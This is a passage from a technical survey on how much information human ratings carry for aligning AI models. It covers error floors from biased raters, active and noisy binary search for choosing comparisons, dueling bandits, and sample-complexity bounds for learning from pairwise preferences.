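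*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) defines a similar quantity for pass/fail rewards, the alignment dimension. Suppose we have d triples, each with a prompt and two outputs, and we pick one output from each. The dimension is the largest d for which, whatever we pick, some possible reward passes all the picked outputs and fails all the others. There are 2ᵈ ways to pick, so learning to choose correctly in all d cases takes d bits.

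They prove that a learner can use rated samples from a base policy to pick good outputs reliably if and only if this dimension is finite. The theorem assumes that the base policy has at least some fixed chance of producing a good output on every prompt. They also cite a result by Joshi and others that, for a finite set of possible rewards, the error after m examples of good outputs is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of rewards, divided by m. The logarithm therefore gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed as well as a lower bound, although the upper bound is for demonstrations, not ratings.

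### *The Alignment Bottleneck*

In the results so far, more ratings could always make up for less informative ones, but *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) claims that they cannot. It models human values U as leading to an internal judgement H, which leads to a label Y. People lose information when they compress their values into a judgement, and again when they express that judgement as a label. By the data-processing inequality, the label carries at most C information about the values, where C is the most that the narrower of the two stages can let through.

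To get a lower bound on error, Cao takes M possible targets and an ideal action for each. An action chosen for the wrong target costs at least L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fano's inequality then gives

average error ≥ L × [1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M]

or zero if the bracket is negative. L matters a great deal. For an ordering, Cao measures error by the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two orders of 20 outputs can differ on a single pair, so if M includes every order, L is only 1/190. With C = 0.16 bits, the floor is then about 0.5% of pairs. If only an exact match counts as success, L is 1 and the floor is 98%.

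An upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m labels,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(0.69 K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Both errors are averages over a distribution of models, and K is the KL divergence, in bits, of that distribution from a distribution fixed before training. This error is measured against the observed labels, and it equals the error against the true target only under further assumptions that link the two.

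Cao shows that the expected value of K is at most mC plus terms for other sources of information, and concludes that one capacity governs both the floor and the ceiling. But if we put mC into the formula, m cancels, so the capacity term adds √(0.35C) to the ceiling however many labels there are. For C = 0.16, that is almost a quarter. The term also grows with C, so more informative raters would produce a weaker guarantee. This happens because mC is only an upper limit on what a model can learn. If all the labels describe one target out of M, the model can learn at most log₂ M bits about it, and that part of the term shrinks as m grows.

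### Whether more labels can cross the floor

Cao's theorem gives a lower bound on the error of a learner that acts on a single feedback signal Y. The bound does not contain m, the number of labels, and Cao infers that more labels alone cannot bring the error below it. But if Y is one label, the 98% bound for 20 outputs means only that one noisy comparison cannot order them. With m labels about the same target, each with independent error, we should replace C with mC. The bound then falls with every label and reaches zero at about 380 labels.

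We could instead let Y stand for the whole record of labels. The theorem still holds, but C is then the capacity of the whole record, which normally grows with its length. Keeping C fixed would assume the disputed claim that additional labels carry no new information.

In Cao's calculation for the upper bound, the information can grow to mC, but each label has a new target, drawn independently of the others. A thousand labels then reveal a little about each of a thousand targets, and the information about any one target never builds up. The floor exists in this situation, which is like that of a chatbot that has to work out what each new user wants from one thumbs-up. Developers who collect comparisons to train one policy are usually in a different situation, because they want all the labels to describe the same target.

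An error floor can remain even then if the labels share a fixed misjudgement. Suppose the target is equally likely to be "prefer A" or "prefer B". The rater has a one in ten chance of misunderstanding the target, which would affect every label, and also presses the wrong button on one label in ten. A single label carries 0.32 bits about the target. Unlimited labels reveal exactly what the rater believes, but that belief carries only 0.53 bits about the target, and the policy is still wrong one time in ten. In Cao's chain, the labels all come from the same judgement H, so together they cannot carry more information about U than H does.

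Asking more people removes this floor only if their misunderstandings are independent, which the one-sided errors that Ghafouri and colleagues found make doubtful.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, seems to reach a more hopeful conclusion about biased raters. Gaikwad considers two possible worlds that differ in which output is better on some share of the prompts. On those prompts, labels favour the better output slightly more than half the time in one world and slightly less than half the time in the other. The paper's lower bound on the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of ratings.

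The calculation, however, treats each label as showing whether the rater chose the better output, which a learner cannot see. Suppose A is better in the first world and B in the second. Raters then choose A slightly more than half the time in both worlds, so the labels look identical and the loss need not shrink at all. Gaikwad proposes flagging the biased prompts and collecting more ratings on them, but this doesn't help unless someone also provides some correct answers.

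Labels can also fail to identify a target even when nobody has misjudged anything. Suppose each user values outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(5Δ), where Δ is how much more they value A. In one population, 65% of users value A more by 0.4, and 35% value B more by 1. If each user makes one comparison, A wins 57% of the time, although B gives users more value on average. In a second population, everyone values A more by 0.06, so A is better on average, and it also wins 57% of the time. The two populations therefore can't be distinguished from one comparison per user, however many users there are.

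*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that this problem affects every training method that gets one comparison per user. For the choice rule above, there are populations in which the best policy gives users at least 2.5 times as much value on average as the method's policy, even with infinitely many users.

Asking the same users again provides the missing information. Two independent answers from the same person would match 86% of the time in the mixed population and 51% of the time in the uniform one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by their average value to users. If the smallest difference between two models is g, the necessary and sufficient number of repeats for each user and task grows only as log(1/g).

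In the simulations, with g between 0.06 and 0.002, one method used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. It still needs many users, because the number required grows roughly as 1/g². The result also assumes that repeated answers are independent, so a person who remembers their first answer and gives it again adds no information.

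## What is gained by choosing which outputs to compare

A rating carries as much information as it can only if the learner asks the rater about the right outputs. In passive learning, the rater judges outputs drawn at random, while in active learning, the learner uses earlier ratings to choose what the rater sees next.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the standard example of searching for a cut-off on a line. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs-up to answers up to a certain length and a thumbs-down to longer ones, and the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 words. An active learner selects a 500-word answer for rating, then one of 250 or 750 words depending on the rating, and keeps halving the range. Ten correct ratings narrow it to less than one word. With answers of random length, the gap between the longest accepted answer and the shortest rejected one averages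 2,000/(m + 2) words after m ratings, so narrowing it to one word takes about 2,000 ratings.

Random questions are wasteful because the learner can soon predict most of the answers. Once the gap is 10 words wide, 99% of random lengths fall outside it, and their ratings carry no information. A thousand ratings of random lengths carry only 9.4 bits in total, less than ten ratings of chosen lengths carry.

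The learner can choose examples from an existing pool instead of writing new ones. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes drawing a large pool of unrated examples, sorting them and using binary search to find where the rating changes. With a thousand examples, this takes about ten ratings, and the learner can infer the rest. The number of ratings needed to reach an error rate of ε on this problem is proportional to 1/ε when examples are picked at random, but only to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

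### Searching with unreliable answers

If the rater is wrong 16% of the time, each rating carries at most 0.37 bits, so finding one of 1,000 cut-offs reliably takes at least 28 ratings. Ordinary binary search never revisits a half it has ruled out, so it finds the right cut-off only if all ten ratings are correct, which happens 17% of the time.

Noisy binary search keeps a probability for every possible cut-off instead:

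1. Give all the cut-offs equal probability.
2. Ask about the median, the length with half of the probability on each side.
3. Multiply the probabilities on the side that the answer favours by 1.68 and those on the other side by 0.32. These are twice the chances that the answer is right and wrong, so the total remains 1.
4. Find the new median and repeat.

The rater first judges a 500-word output. After a thumbs-up, the probability that the cut-off is above 500 words is 84%, and the new median is 702. If the rater then gives a 702-word output a thumbs-down, the next output is 582 words long. A wrong answer makes the true cut-off less probable but doesn't eliminate it, so later answers can correct the mistake.

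At the median, both ratings are equally likely, so the rating carries the full channel capacity of 1 − H(e) bits, where e is the error rate. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) proves that the expected information depends only on the noise and on how evenly the learner's prediction, given earlier answers, is split between the possible answers. A comparison slightly off the median loses little information. If the learner thinks one side is 70% likely to be right, the rating carries 0.31 bits instead of 0.37, but at 90% it carries only 0.14.

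Every question yields the full capacity if the learner can always ask at the exact median and the errors are independent, with a known rate that is the same for every question and both answers.

The median rule comes from communication theory. In 1963 Horstein considered a sender who wants to convey a number over a noisy binary channel and can see which bits arrive. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a scheme in which the sender always transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution for it. A rater who answers the learner's questions acts as the sender but doesn't need to know a code, because the learner does the encoding by choosing the questions. Shayevitz and Feder proved in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching* (2009) that Horstein's scheme achieves the channel's capacity,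 as had long been conjectured.

In 1974 Burnashev and Zigangirov gave a version for a finite number of positions. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, state its guarantee. To find one of n positions with a failure probability of at most δ, the average number of questions is at most

(1/C) × [log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − e)/e)]

where C is the capacity. For 1,000 cut-offs, 16% errors and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 46. A simpler method is to ask each question of an ordinary binary search 11 times and take the majority answer. That succeeds 96% of the time but uses 110 ratings, or about 71 if each vote stops as soon as six ratings agree.

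A better formula does not always mean fewer ratings in practice. Two earlier algorithms beat repetition when there are enough positions, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better one needs more than 10 to the power of 100 billion. Their own method used 2.3 times fewer questions than repetition in a test with a billion positions.

They also drop the assumption of a constant error rate, because a rater may be close to tossing a coin about lengths near the cut-off. Their learner only has to find a length at which the chance of a thumbs-up is within some margin of 50%. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the capacity in the formula is 0.029 bits, and even the leading term for 1,000 lengths is 343 questions. (The next section examines the cost of such close calls.)

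### Targets with several features

Most targets are not points on a line, so they have no median. For these, *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a method in which the learner lists N candidate targets, then repeatedly asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly and discards those that disagree with the answer.

This is efficient only if questions with a fairly even split exist, and Nowak gives two conditions that ensure this. First, it must be possible to get from any question to any other in small steps, with at most k candidates changing their answer at each step. If nearly all the candidates answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, some question along the way must then split them fairly evenly, unless few candidates remain. Second, some mixture of questions must draw both answers from every candidate. The coherence parameter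 c\* measures how one-sided the answers are under the best mixture, from 0 when every candidate answers "yes" exactly half the time to 1 when some candidate always gives the same answer. The number of questions is then at most

log₂ N / log₂(1/λ), rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c\*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2)

These conditions hold for the weighted-feature rewards of the previous section, where 119 arbitrary yes-or-no questions were enough for 10 features and a 1% tolerance. For such targets k = 1 and c\* = 0, so by Nowak's result comparisons need at most 1.71 times as many answers, or 204 correct ratings. This requires that the learner can show pairs that differ in any combination of features, and that the target is one of the listed candidates.

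Nobody could run this search as described, because the list could contain up to 2¹¹⁹ candidates. The search shows that the ratings could suffice, but it doesn't show that a computer could choose which ones to request. Nowak also proves a guarantee for noisy answers, using a method that adjusts the candidates' probabilities instead of eliminating candidates. With 16% errors, that guarantee requires over 1,200 ratings for a 95% chance of success, while capacity alone would suggest 325.

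Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a problem closer to rating a fixed set of outputs. Each of n items has a known position in d dimensions, such as measured features, and a rater ranks the items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. (Rewards that are weighted sums of features are a special case.) The number of possible rankings then grows roughly as n²ᵈ. For 100 items and 10 features, specifying a ranking takes about 100 bits, compared with 525 bits for an arbitrary order.

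The algorithm goes through the items in random order and compares each new item with those already ranked. It asks the rater only when the result can't be inferred from earlier answers and the items' known positions. Each answer can shrink the region that could contain the ideal point, so more of the later results can be inferred. For n items with d features, the average number of questions is at most a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items and correct answers, the average never exceeded twice the minimum, which is about 200 of the 4,950 pairs when there are 10 features. With random pairs, a learner would need more than 4,600 to have a 50% chance of determining the whole ranking, because a random selection is likely to miss one of the few close comparisons that settle it.

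These are averages over all possible rankings. With two or more features, some arrangements of the items require at least n − 1 comparisons in the worst case.

The savings were smaller with human judgements. Jamieson and Nowak used human similarity judgements of 100 audio signals, and ranked the signals by their similarity to each one in turn. Asking the same person again may produce the same mistake, so the algorithm decided each question by a vote over comparisons with other signals. With a two-dimensional map of the signals, it requested comparisons for 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. Rankings read directly off the map disagreed on 23%. The 14.5% also excludes the judgements used to build the map, which came from the same dataset.

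### Targets for which choosing hardly helps

Suppose a policy must refuse one topic out of 1,000 and may discuss the rest, but the learner doesn't know which topic is forbidden. It can ask for a rating of an answer on any topic. Identifying the forbidden topic takes 10 bits, but the first rating carries 0.011 bits because the answer is almost certainly acceptable. Each acceptable answer rules out one topic, so the search takes about 500 ratings on average, whether the learner picks the topics carefully or goes through them in random order.

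Nowak shows that no method can do much better on a class like this, where each candidate differs from the rest only on its own small region. Here c\* is almost 1, and the guarantee is no better than checking every candidate. The difficulty comes from the form of the questions, since ten answers would be enough if the rater could answer "is the forbidden topic among these 500?"

| Target | Bits | Chosen ratings | Random ratings |
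|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off among 1,000 lengths | 10 | 10 | about 2,000 |
| The order of 100 items with 10 features | about 100 | about 200 | over 4,600 |
| One forbidden topic among 1,000 | 10 | about 500 | about 500 |

All the figures assume correct answers and random topics that do not repeat. The cut-off and the forbidden topic need the same number of bits, so a target's size in bits does not determine how much active learning can save.

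Dasgupta shows that the difficulty can vary even within one class of targets. Suppose the rater objects to a single continuous range of answer lengths. If the range covers 10% of answers, about ten random ratings are likely to find one example inside it, and binary search can then locate both ends quickly. If it covers 0.1%, finding the first example takes about a thousand ratings. Active learning can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed to learn the boundary of a behaviour, but it does little to help find a rare exception.

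### Choosing pairs for language models

In theory, a learner can choose outputs by how informative their ratings will be. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) select the policy that maximises expected reward plus a weighted term for the mutual information between the resulting data and the environment. They prove that total regret, the reward lost while learning, grows at most in proportion to √(T log K) over T episodes, where K is related to the covering number of the possible environments, so the average loss per episode shrinks as √(log K / T). This bound does not show how many ratings the method saves over random pairs. The mutual-information term includes rewards at each step that the learner never observes, so it can exceed the one bit that a comparison provides.

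*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) measured how many comparisons can be saved by choosing pairs well, using a simulation without a language model. The simulation gave 100 items hidden scores and generated noisy comparisons from them. The baseline fitted a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, arranges the items in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The baseline needed more than 17,500, about seven times as many, before its scores correlated better with the hidden ones than Swiss InfoGain's did.

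The quantity p(1 − p) approximates the entropy of the answer, not its mutual information with the scores. If two items are tied, p(1 − p) stays at its maximum however often raters compare them, even though each further answer adds less information than the last. The method must therefore also vary the pairings. The simulation gave the learner all 100 items from the start, each with its own score, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that no one has rated.

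Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested active selection with a small language model, Pythia-70M. The policy wrote several candidate answers to each prompt, and PairRM, an existing reward model, replaced the human rater. The baseline sent PairRM two randomly chosen candidates. The active method estimated the uncertainty in the roughly 512 last-layer weights of the new reward model and drew plausible values for them. It picked the candidate that scored best under one draw and paired it with either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of beating it was most uncertain. A setting controlled the mix of these two choices.

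| Ratings | Runs | Accuracy with random pairs | Accuracy with chosen pairs, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

All five settings beat the baseline at both sizes, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But the best setting differed between the two experiments, and the figures for 3,500 ratings come from a single run. The smaller experiment used 500 test pairs, so each run's accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points from chance alone. The baseline did no better with 2.5 times as many ratings, so we cannot estimate from these results how many random ratings would match the chosen ones. Cercola and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward model, not whether the policy improved, and they name tests with human raters as future work.

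### Why practical savings are smaller

One reason is that these reward models are still far from accurate. In theory, active learning on a cut-off helps by replacing 1/ε with log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. The ratio of the two is about 100 at an error rate of 0.1%, but only about 2 at 40%. These ratios are rough because the formulas leave out constants, but reward models with 55% to 64% accuracy should not be expected to show large savings.

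Developers also collect ratings in batches. Cercola and colleagues updated their model after every 200 ratings, so questions within a batch were chosen without using the latest answers. If the goal is to locate a single cut-off on a line, 200 questions fixed in advance divide the line into at most 201 intervals, so they yield at most 7.7 bits even if every answer is correct. Eight questions can yield 8 bits if each is chosen using the previous answers. Fewer questions in a batch are wasted when the target has many features, because different questions can test different features.

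The learner also has to estimate which questions are informative, and may be wrong. In the work that produced the backflip, Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several reward models disagreed. Cercola and colleagues point out that this made performance worse on some tasks. Nowak warns that when the conditions for generalised binary search fail, the search may select unsuitable questions and converge on the wrong target. The proposed safeguard is to spend a third of the n ratings on chosen questions, a third on random ones, and the last third on cases where the two resulting answers disagree. The expected error is then at most √(3/n) higher than that of learning from n/3 random ratings, but two-thirds of the ratings no longer go to the search.

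The most basic limit is that a selection rule can only choose among outputs the policy writes. Suppose a rater's ideal length is 800 words and the rater prefers whichever answer is closer to it, but the policy only writes answers of 180 to 220 words. Comparing two of them shows whether the ideal is above or below their midpoint, which always lies between 180 and 220. The rater will prefer the longer answer every time. If the ideal could initially have been anywhere up to 1,000 words, unlimited comparisons show only that it is above 220, which is 0.36 bits of information. No selection rule can yield more, because the policy doesn't write any answers above 220 words. Both answers in a pair are also far from ideal and similar in quality, so a real rater would often pick the wrong one.

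Drawing more outputs can help if the policy sometimes writes longer answers. If one answer in 10,000 is near 800 words, it takes about 10,000 samples to get one, but the rater needs to see only a few of them. Dasgupta proves more generally that when useful questions are rare in the pool, a learner needs either many unrated examples or many ratings. Training on the first ratings can also move the policy towards longer answers and make new comparisons possible. But if each round of training raises the maximum length by 20 words, reaching 800 words takes 29 rounds, because the learner can't jump to the middle of the remaining range as binary search does.

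Training can also make the pool less varied, because a policy often becomes more predictable as it improves, and two of its answers to the same prompt may be nearly identical. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) therefore compares an output from the latest policy with one from an earlier policy, and requests a rating only if randomly drawn reward models disagree enough about the pair. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) compares outputs with those of a fixed baseline policy. Both methods keep the pairs different for longer, but the rater still sees only the kinds of answers that these policies produce.

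## Dueling bandits and the cost of close comparisons

Besides taking users' time, a system that learns from their ratings has to show them outputs that may be poor. Dueling bandits are the standard model of this problem. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, introduced them with the example of a newly installed search engine. The engine has K ways of ranking results, and nobody knows which one suits the new customer. For each query, it mixes results from two rankings, and the user's clicks show which ranking the user prefers.

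In a dueling bandit problem, a learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one wins. If the best option would beat the first pick with probability 1/2 + x and the second with probability 1/2 + y, the regret for that round is x + y. Regret is zero only if the learner picks the best option twice. That duel carries no information, so every informative duel adds regret.

Yue and colleagues propose an algorithm called Interleaved Filter, which keeps one option as a candidate and duels it against each of the other K − 1 options in turn. It drops options that prove clearly worse and replaces the candidate with an option that proves clearly better. If the best option beats the runner-up with probability 1/2 + δ, the expected regret over T rounds is at most a constant times (K/δ) log T. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

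The guarantee assumes that the options have a consistent order and consistent margins. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins and by no more than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions.

### When no option is best

In *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) assume much less, only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half of the time. One of their datasets compares six ranking methods for a search engine of scientific papers. The first method beats the second 55% of the time, and the second beats the fourth 55% of the time, but the first beats the fourth only 54% of the time. This slightly violates the condition on margins, but the first method is still the Condorcet winner because it beats all five others.

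Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Then there is no Condorcet winner, so regret has to be defined differently.

One replacement is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the largest number of others. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a lower bound for this case that also grows as log T. But in the cycle each option beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners despite A's large margin over B.

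*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the von Neumann winner instead. This is a lottery over the options, with probabilities set so that no single option beats the lottery's pick more than half of the time. Such a lottery always exists. In the example, it gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. A language model can implement the lottery directly, because it already gives each output a probability. But this target is harder to specify, because the learner has to estimate the margins as well as who wins each pair. If A beat B only 60% of the time, for instance, the lottery would give each option 1/3.

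### Why near-ties are expensive

Suppose one of two options wins with probability 1/2 + δ, and the learner has no idea which. A duel then carries 1 − H(1/2 + δ) bits about the answer. Entropy reaches its peak of 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, where its slope is zero and its second derivative is −4/ln 2. For small δ, the first term that remains is therefore half of the second derivative times δ²:

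1 − H(1/2 + δ) ≈ (2/ln 2) δ² ≈ 2.9 δ²

In the Bradley-Terry model, a small score gap Δ shifts the chance of winning from 1/2 by about Δ/4, so a duel carries about 0.18 Δ² bits. Halving the gap therefore divides the information by about four.

| Preference | Bits per duel | Duels per bit | Duels for a majority vote that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 to 27 | 0.16 | 6 | 11 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.029 | 34 | about 65 |
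| 55 to 45 | 0.0072 | 138 | about 270 |
| 51 to 49 | 0.00029 | about 3,500 | about 6,800 |

The direction of a preference is only one bit, but 3,500 duels are not enough to settle it when the preference is 51 to 49. A majority vote over that many duels is right 88% of the time. Later duels partly repeat the information from earlier ones.

Whether the learner should settle a near-tie depends on how long it will use the answer. Each duel adds δ to the regret, and settling the question takes on the order of 1/δ² duels, so the total regret is proportional to 1/δ. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always picked the worse option of a 51-to-49 pair would add only 20 to its regret, and it couldn't reliably identify the better option in that time. The hardest margin for a learner with T rounds is around 1/√T, or one percentage point for 10,000 rounds, because much smaller margins matter less and much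 larger ones are quick to detect. This is why worst-case regret bounds usually grow as √T, while bounds for a fixed set of margins grow as log T.

### What it takes to rule out an option

Komiyama and colleagues work out the constant in the log T bound. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem with a Condorcet winner. If option i loses to option j and wins their duels with probability μ, then ruling out i by comparing it with j takes at least about

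log₂ T / (1 − H(μ)) duels

as T becomes large. Komiyama and colleagues write the denominator as the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability μ and a fair coin. Measured in bits, this is exactly the capacity of a duel. The learner must therefore collect log₂ T bits of evidence against every option except the best. An option ruled out by mistake could cost regret in all the remaining rounds, so the chance of that mistake has to fall to about 1/T, and an event with that probability has a surprisal of log₂ T bits.

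With a million rounds, log₂ T is about 20 bits. Ruling out an option that loses to the best by 60 to 40 takes about 690 duels, and ruling out one that loses by 51 to 49 takes about 69,000. For the six ranking methods, where the best wins 54% to 61% of its duels against each of the others, the formula gives about 11,000 duels in total. Three pairs among the five losing methods are tied or split 51 to 49. An overseer would have to settle those pairs to get the full ranking, but a learner can find the best method without doing so.

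Comparing an option with one other than the best can sometimes rule it out with less regret. In an example from the paper, the best of four options beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Comparing one of these three with the option that beats it 90% of the time doubles the regret per duel, since both options are worse than the best. But each duel carries 18 times as much information, so the total regret is about a ninth of that from comparing it with the best option.

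RMED, the first algorithm to match the lower bound including its constant, keeps a running total of the evidence against each option. For every opponent that has won most of its duels with the option, it adds the number of duels between the two, multiplied by the capacity calculated from their results. An option remains a contender as long as its total is within about log₂ t bits of the lowest total, where t is the current round. The simplest version usually duels contenders with the current favourite, and another version estimates which opponent would rule out a contender with the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues also show that the bound is the same if the learner knows beforehand that the options have a consistent order, so that knowledge does not reduce regret in the long run.

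### The price of a bit

A bound that adds up margins pair by pair is awkward when there are many related outputs. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, give a more general account. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. For each round, they define the information ratio:

Γ = (expected regret)² / (expected bits learned about which option is best)

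*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost per bit. The near-tie calculation shows why the regret is squared. While the learner is still undecided, a duel between near-tied options incurs regret δ and gives 2.9 δ² bits, so the ratio stays at about 0.35 however small the margin is.

If Γ never exceeds some value G, the total regret over T rounds is at most

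√(G × H × T)

where H is the entropy, at the start, of which option is best. The proof takes three steps. By definition, the regret in each round is the square root of Γ times the bits learned in that round. The sum of T such square roots is largest when every round contributes the same number of bits. And the bits learned in all the rounds together cannot exceed H, because the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with.

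For K unrelated options with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most 0.35K when we measure information in bits. With eight options, 10,000 rounds, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for one output per round, H is 3 bits and the regret is at most 288 if each option is equally likely to be the best. If one option is already 90% likely to be the best and the others share the rest equally, H is 0.75 bits and the bound falls to 144. When rewards are weighted sums of d features, d replaces K, because a rating of one output then gives information about the others.

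These figures do not apply directly to duels, because the theorem assumes that the learner can calculate its reward from what it observes. The learner can do this with a thumbs-up but not with a comparison between two outputs of unknown quality.

In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) ask how much regret a learner must incur if it gathers at most R bits. They imagine a learner that joins late and can either catch up by making mistakes or get information from an outside source. For K options and T rounds, they prove that the worst-case regret is at least proportional to √(TK log K / R), for R up to log₂ K. Thompson sampling with R bits has regret of at most a constant times log K × √(KT/R). Both bounds fall as 1/√R, so four times as many bits would halve both bounds. They differ by a factor of √(log K), which is about 3 for a thousand options, so the relationship between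 bits and regret is only approximate. The analysis also assumes that outside information is available regardless of what the learner has done so far, which isn't true of a rater who can only judge the policy's own outputs.

Shufaro and colleagues also tested the idea on 200-question sets from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A small model answered each question unless the system gave up 0.1 points to ask a larger one. The system chose between the models by measuring, in bits, how far the small model's probabilities for the four answers were from an even split. With Gemma 2B as the small model and half of the questions going to the large one, regret was 38, compared with 44.5 when the system chose those questions at random. The paper says this advantage grows as the system uses the large model more, but in these results it shrinks, from 6.5 points to 3.6 at 70% and 1 at 90%. The test shows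 that measuring uncertainty in bits helps decide when to ask the larger model, but it didn't involve ratings or training, so it is only indirect evidence about the bounds.

### From options to policies

A language model has far too many possible outputs to duel them one by one, so it has to generalise from some prompts and answers to others. The simplest theory of this treats a prompt as a situation and a whole answer as one action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner receives n comparisons collected in advance.

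Zhu and colleagues prove that the obvious method, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood and then choosing the output with the highest estimated reward, can fail. In some problems the resulting policy loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however large n is, because an output that raters rarely saw can get a high score by luck. A pessimistic version lowers the scores of outputs that the comparisons cover poorly. Its loss is proportional to √(d/n) if the data cover the outputs that a good policy would choose.

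Under this rate, halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. Halving the error in a weight adds one bit of precision, so after the first n comparisons, the next 3n add only about d bits in total, one for each weight. With 10 features, going from 10,000 to 40,000 comparisons adds about 10 bits, or 0.0003 bits per comparison. A learner that chose its own pairs would face the same slowdown. The binary searches in the previous section were fast because their error rate was constant, but in the Bradley-Terry model, finer questions are closer to ties, so the error rate rises toward one half.

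The √(d/n) rate describes the worst problem for each n. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) instead keep the problem fixed as n grows. With a finite set of prompts and answers and a unique best answer to each prompt, the expected loss of their method falls as e^(−cn/h), where c is a constant and h measures the problem's difficulty, which grows as the reward gaps narrow. They prove that no method can improve on this rate except in the value of c. The error of a majority vote also falls exponentially for a fixed preference, but close preferences need many more comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, the vote is wrong about 26% of the time for a 51-to-49 preference, but less than once in a billion times for a 60-to-40 preference. Choosing from a finite list takes a fixed number of bits, whereas estimating weights more precisely can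 always take more.

Chen and Tan also prove that no algorithm can drive the loss to zero for every possible set of weights, however large the dataset, if two answers differ in a feature whose effect the comparisons cannot isolate.

Wang and colleagues consider policies that take many actions in a row, and ask whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from numerical rewards. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the rater. When the algorithm needs the reward for a sequence of actions, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the earlier ratings give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without consulting the rater. If they don't, the rater compares the sequence with a fixed reference sequence many times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons the sequence wins into a score.

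The algorithm needs no more practice than it would with numerical rewards. It needs at most about d²/(α²g²) ratings, ignoring logarithms, where g is the reward error it can tolerate. A curve turns each score difference into a chance of winning, and α is its smallest slope over the possible differences. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still be a surprise. The number of ratings in this formula doesn't depend on the amount of practice, which fits the backflip experiment, where the ratings specified only the goal.

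The theorem requires that the learner know the curve and that its slope be positive everywhere. Wang and colleagues show that without these conditions it can be impossible to identify the best policy, even with perfectly accurate raters. Suppose one policy always produces a middling result, and another produces the best result half the time and the worst the other half. Error-free comparisons show the order of the three results but not whether the middling one is closer in quality to the best or the worst, so they can't show which policy is better. Noisy comparisons can, because how often raters pick the worse of two results indicates how large the gap between them is.

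### When rewards cover a wide range

The slope α is a serious problem for the Bradley-Terry model because the curve flattens as the score difference grows. At a difference of 10 points, the slope is only 0.000045, which makes the factor 1/α² nearly 500 million. This factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, by Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, has a similar factor in its analysis of pass/fail labels. The learner gets one label after each attempt. Each attempt has a score, a weighted sum of known features, and the same curve converts the score into the chance of a pass. The bound on regret over N attempts grows as √N, the usual rate, but it also contains a factor of √κ, where κ can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. If every attempt has a score of −10, about one attempt in 22,000 passes,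 and each label has an entropy of 0.0007 bits.

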